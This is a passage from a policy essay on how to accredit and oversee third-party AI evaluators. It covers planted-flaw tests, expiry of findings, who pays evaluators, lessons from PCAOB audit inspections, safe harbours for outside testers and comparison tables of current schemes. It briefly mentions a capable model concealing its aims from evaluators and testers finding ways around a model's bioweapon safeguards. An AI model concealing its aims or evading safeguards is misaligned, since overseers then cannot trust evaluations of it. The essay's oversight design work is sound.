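Planted flaws can only represent problems the accreditor has imagined, and evaluators may train for the test and neglect everything else. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator would notice a highly capable model concealing its aims. A poor score is much more informative, because an evaluator that misses known flaws is unlikely to be reliable on unknown ones. The test works best as an entry requirement, with scores reported separately for each type of flaw.

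For some questions, such as whether a developer's overall case for safety is convincing, an accreditor cannot plant a known answer. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, written for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, that accountants settled most questions about independence and reporting long ago, and that the real shortage is of criteria for judging AI systems. He cites the audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, where the big accounting firms could check procedures but the field was not ready to assess how algorithms behaved. For questions without a known answer, an accreditor can have a second evaluator repeat the work with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Frequent disagreement would show that a single evaluator's verdict deserves little weight, though agreement would not prove that both were right.

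### Print the scope and say when approval ends

Google's brand-safety accreditation was for YouTube, but advertisers could easily read it as covering ads on other companies' websites. To avoid similar confusion, an AI evaluator's accreditation should name the kinds of work it covers. In an example from Kalkar and colleagues, an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically qualify to assess hacking ability. Each of the evaluator's findings should also state its scope: the model version, the permitted uses, the tools connected to the model and anything the evaluator could not examine.

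Findings about AI go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at leading developers at about two months.

If every change cancelled a finding, developers would pay for evaluations that expired almost at once. But developers who decided for themselves which changes mattered would have a reason to call most of them minor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which changes should trigger a new review. They suggest checking a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing its models after major releases or incidents, and monitoring behaviour automatically in between.

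The best compromise is to write down the conditions under which a finding lapses before anyone knows the result. A finding could lapse when the developer retrains the model, removes a safeguard or gives the model a new ability such as making payments, and after six months even if nothing changes. Automatic checks are necessary because, according to Brundage and colleagues, providers sometimes substitute a weaker or compressed model without notice. Once a finding lapses, the public register would list the current version as not assessed, rather than as failed.

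### Stop developers choosing and paying their evaluators

Companies seeking an audited seal from the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) choose their own audit firm, as polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. American AI laws address only part of this problem. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, sets up a state process for approving AI evaluators. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an evaluator take market-rate fees from the company it assesses but bans payment that depends on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar ban in Illinois, where the developer hires the auditor. An evaluator paid in full for an unwelcome report could still lose next year's contract because of it.

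Four alternatives would loosen that tie:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees from developers | No developer pays its own evaluator | A voluntary pool with six payers is fragile |
| Assignment by the accreditor | Developers cannot shop for a lenient evaluator | The accreditor may favour organisations it knows |
| Payment by insurers | Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care mainly about losses they have to cover |
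| Public money | Evaluators do not depend on the industry | Politicians can cut the budget |

Assignment determines who chooses the evaluator, so an accreditor can combine it with the other three options, which determine who pays. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund run separately from the body that approves evaluators. Evaluators would bid for each job with a detailed plan, and a committee would compare prices only among bids that met the technical requirements. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick another. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for finding more faults. Staff of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation co-wrote the paper, and organisations like theirs could benefit if governments financed more evaluation.

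A compulsory pool combined with assignment is the best of the options, though it has drawbacks. Developers can reasonably object that they would have to show valuable secrets to people they had not chosen, and that a leak could help criminals as well as competitors. Assignment also achieves little if only two organisations can do the job. The accreditor can require security checks before any evaluator joins the pool, and while the pool is small it could offer each developer three names and let the developer strike out one.

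Insurers could contribute to the pool but should not control it, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay. Public money suits research on testing methods, which benefits everyone.

A developer could start without waiting for a law. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta used an irrevocable trust to finance the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, initially with $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on Meta for more. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new payment models by the end of the year. Under the White House accord, the largest developers are instead to hire their own auditors by 31 December.

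### What happened when inspectors checked the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, provides the best evidence on how to oversee organizations that check others. It is a model for financing an accreditor because it collects compulsory fees from listed companies and broker-dealers, who cannot stop paying over a critical report. It is not a model for assigning evaluators, since companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

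CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes how the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms. Inspectors visit firms every year if they have 100 or more listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. They select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it with the board. The firm can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, for a review. The board must report publicly on every inspection, but its criticisms of a firm's quality controls can stay private.

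Inspection seems to have changed auditors' behaviour. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* describes research by Daniel Aobdia, who had access to the inspection data while working at the board. Firms spent more time on a client's audit and did better work after a critical inspection of it, but cut their hours and did worse work after a clean one. An AI accreditor should therefore avoid telling evaluators that they won't be checked again for a while.

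Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after inspectors reported more deficiencies in such audits. They also note that many auditors objected in interviews that the deficiencies were differences in professional judgement. AI evaluators could make the same objection with more justification, since their methods are less settled.

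Before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) existed, American accounting firms reviewed one another. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared the two systems using several measures, including how often companies had to correct their published accounts. It found that the board's reports distinguished good auditors from poor ones, but found no evidence that the peer reviews did. This is a reason to be cautious about letting AI evaluators accredit one another.

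Investors seem to value the inspections too. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that markets reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. CFO reports on a study by Nemit Shroff of the MIT Sloan School of Management, which found that companies raised more outside capital after the board published its report on their auditor. The size of the change depended on what the report contained, so publishing the reports seems to have mattered as well as the inspections.

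Recent results are harder to interpret. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the Big Four firms' inspected audits in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 28 to 5 percent in a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds that chance explains the overall drop in 2025 at 1 in 14,000. The auditors may have improved, or the inspectors may have become lenient. The author suspects leniency, because the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff, but admits that this is speculation.

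An inspector with guaranteed fees can still be vulnerable if its overseer controls its leadership and spending. Fixed terms for board members and a budget set several years ahead would help protect an AI accreditor from this kind of control. Outsiders noticed the sudden improvement because the board publishes comparable figures every year. The MRC publishes nothing similar about its audits.

### Publish the results but not the tests

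The MRC uses "revoked" both for Nielsen's lost radio markets and for Meta's decision to leave. An AI accreditor should instead say whether an evaluator resigned, failed a planted test or broke a conflict-of-interest rule. It should also publish each evaluator's scores and the number of criticisms it dropped after the evaluator objected. A similar count from the PCAOB might have settled the argument about its 2025 results.

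The planted cases have to stay secret while they are in use, or evaluators will prepare for them and developers may train models on them. The accreditor can publish cases once it has replaced them, so that critics can judge whether they were realistic.

Evaluators' findings about developers need more protection, because they can reveal trade secrets or ways to misuse a model. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer and the accreditor, and to a regulator or court when the developer has to correct something. The public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, what it concluded and how far the conclusion extends. In Illinois, developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

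That gap matters when a developer redacts a lot, as Anthropic did with METR's November study. An accreditor that had read the full study could at least tell the public whether the redacted evidence supported its conclusion.

Publicity may make developers less willing to grant access, and a public sanction over a disputed judgement could ruin a small evaluator. Graded outcomes would reduce the second risk. Kalkar and colleagues suggest three: accepted, accepted with corrections, and materially deficient. The evaluator should be able to reply before publication but not to prevent it. The risk to access will last as long as access is voluntary. That is a reason to make access compulsory rather than keep outcomes secret, because secrecy would leave the public unable to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

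### Protect outside testers and answer them

Adalytics, which had no accreditation, raised problems that accredited audits had not brought to public attention, and DoubleVerify sued it. People who test AI models without an invitation take similar risks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a safe harbour. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules.

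Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Testers would have to disclose problems responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information and otherwise obey the law. Developers could already promise much of this protection by contract, as many companies do for people who report security holes in software.

Safe harbours could also protect a competitor making unfair accusations, or someone who uses "research" as an excuse to extract dangerous instructions from a model. Adalytics, for example, competes with some of the companies it criticised. The protection should depend on testers declaring their commercial interests and giving the company a short time, perhaps two weeks, to check the evidence before publication. It need not cover false statements about a rival.

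According to Kalkar and colleagues, the proposed Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would protect a careless licensed evaluator but not an outsider who exposed its mistakes.

Accreditors should also have to respond to complaints. The MRC rebutted Adalytics' bot study without testing its examples, and apparently never answered the senators publicly. A second California law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. CalMatters reports that it authorises a state agency to investigate alleged violations and makes a violation grounds for removal. But authorising an agency to investigate doesn't oblige it to. A better rule would require the accreditor to check any complaint that comes with evidence and publish its findings within 30 days. It could dismiss repetitive or frivolous complaints if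 it gave a reason.

### Make it costly to leave

Google and The Trade Desk let their TAG seals lapse without any obvious loss of business. AI developers could leave the voluntary White House accord just as easily, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force.

Illinois and California have each enacted half of a stronger system. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The auditor must be competent, but no public body decides who qualifies. California will have a public body that approves evaluators, but SB 813 does not require developers to hire one. Developers have a milder incentive to do so, since courts may treat an audit as relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system.

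The Illinois requirement also has weaknesses. Auditors check whether a developer follows its own published plan, so a company can make the audit easier by promising less. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Such laws are also hard to pass. New York dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiations that, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the industry heavily influenced.

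Governments can move faster as customers. A purchasing rule that required an accredited evaluation would work as Procter & Gamble's demand for TAG seals once did, but would be just as easy to drop. Insurers could make evaluation a condition of cover, but Brundage and colleagues say governments must first clarify which AI risks insurers may exclude.

To avoid locking in today's immature methods, which worries critics of a legal mandate, a statute can specify only which developers need an evaluation, how often, and what access they must give. The accreditor would set the technical requirements and revise them without new legislation. Purchasing rules are the best way to start, but a mandate is more likely than they are to last when a large developer wants to leave the scheme.

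### Keep evaluators out of the repair business

An AI evaluator that sold safeguards would have the same conflict of interest as an ad verification vendor that measures the traffic its own filter let through. It would also have an incentive to find faults it could charge to fix, and later to report that the fixes had worked.

American law bars financial auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling repairs or advice to those they evaluate. Developers may object that the people who found a flaw often understand it best, and that bringing in someone else could delay an urgent fix. This is a serious drawback in a field with a few hundred specialists. But an evaluator that leaves the design and sale of the fix to others can still explain the flaw and say what evidence would show that it is gone, as Kalkar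 and colleagues propose, and then test again.

This rule would not cover every commercial tie. Accenture, for example, helps sell Claude to corporate customers, which is different from selling repairs to Anthropic. An accreditor would need a separate rule against evaluators with a commercial interest in the success of the model they evaluate. That rule should also cover individual staff. AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with the company they are auditing, according to CalMatters.

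### Name who has to act

In Adalytics' study, one verification tool correctly identified a bot, but The Trade Desk still bought the ad space. METR likewise cannot make Anthropic act on its warnings.

Before an evaluation starts, the developer should record who will receive a serious finding, how long that person has to respond and which responses are acceptable. For example, if an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, the executive in charge of the release could have seven days to fix it, restrict access or justify the risk to the board in writing. The accreditor would check that a response arrived. Boards are a natural place to send such findings. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the accord have also set a January date for board reviews.

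*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype assurance process that includes a table of responsibilities for each stage of a system's life. The researchers tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and found early signs that it was usable. Neither case involved a decision comparable to withholding a leading model from the market.

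If evaluators could also stop a release, a false alarm would be very expensive, and they might soften their findings to avoid causing one. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave the consequences to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. That division makes sense if some public authority sees the evidence and can act on it. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the audit law, and that office has no explicit right to the full report. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow intervention only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Below that threshold, a written duty to respond may be all that stops a developer from ignoring a finding.

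### What the rules would cost small evaluators

Planted tests would add the most work. If each case took one person a working day, 60 cases would take 12 weeks and 300 would take 60 weeks, more than twice the effort of METR's largest study of Anthropic. It would be unreasonable to demand 300 cases from every evaluator, so an accreditor could start with 60 in the evaluator's speciality and add more each year. Many of the cases could be errors planted in documents, because these take less time to check.

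An accreditor should decide how often to inspect an AI evaluator based mainly on the stakes of the evaluator's work. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compared accounting firms outside the Big Four and found that clients of firms that the board inspected every year paid significantly higher fees than clients of firms it inspected every three years, though they may also have received better audits. Inspecting small AI evaluators less often would save them money, but a team of five that judges whether a leading model could help build a biological weapon needs more scrutiny than a large firm that tests customer-service chatbots.

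Several measures would keep small organisations in the market. Kalkar and colleagues would accept written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations from a small evaluator instead of requiring a compliance department. They would also let specialists work together under one accountable lead, and use part of the pooled fund for newcomers. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also warn that evaluators with little capital may refuse the riskiest models for fear of being sued.

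Planted tests could also help unknown teams, because finding 60 out of 60 flaws is better evidence of competence than a long client list. Printing the scope of an approval and declining to sell repairs add little to an evaluator's direct expenses. The cost of secure premises and legal cover is more likely to exclude small teams, so the pooled fund should pay for those first.

### How current schemes compare

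The table covers schemes that approve AI evaluators or require developers to use them. It leaves out ISO certification, which applies to developers' procedures. It also leaves out the White House accord and Britain's roadmap, because their detailed requirements are still unwritten. The EU scores well on scope because its AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. California's column combines SB 813 and AB 1405. "Open" means the responsible body has yet to decide, and a dash means published descriptions of the scheme include no such provision.

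| Rule | Singapore | EU notified bodies | California | Illinois | Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Kalkar and colleagues (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test evaluators with planted flaws | – | – | Open | – | Partly: repeat audits | Yes |
| Print scope and end approval after changes | Partly: lasts 12 months | Yes | Open | Partly: yearly audit | Yes | Yes |
| Stop developers choosing and paying evaluators | No | No | No | No | Open | Yes |
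| Publish results and sanctions | – | Partly: list of approved bodies | Open | Partly: redacted reports | Partly: summaries and quality ratings | Partly: public statements |
| Protect outside testers and answer them | – | Partly: Commission can investigate | Partly: agency can investigate | – | Partly: safe harbours | Partly: complaints can prompt reviews |
| Make it costly to leave | No | Yes, for some high-risk systems | Partly: audits count in court | Yes, from 2028 | Yes | Yes |
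| Bar evaluators from selling fixes | – | Yes | Partly: conflict-of-interest rules | Partly: no financial interest | Yes | Yes |
| Name who has to act | Partly: customer accepts the risk | Yes: no approval, no sale | – | Partly: attorney general can seek fines | Partly: report goes to the board | Yes |
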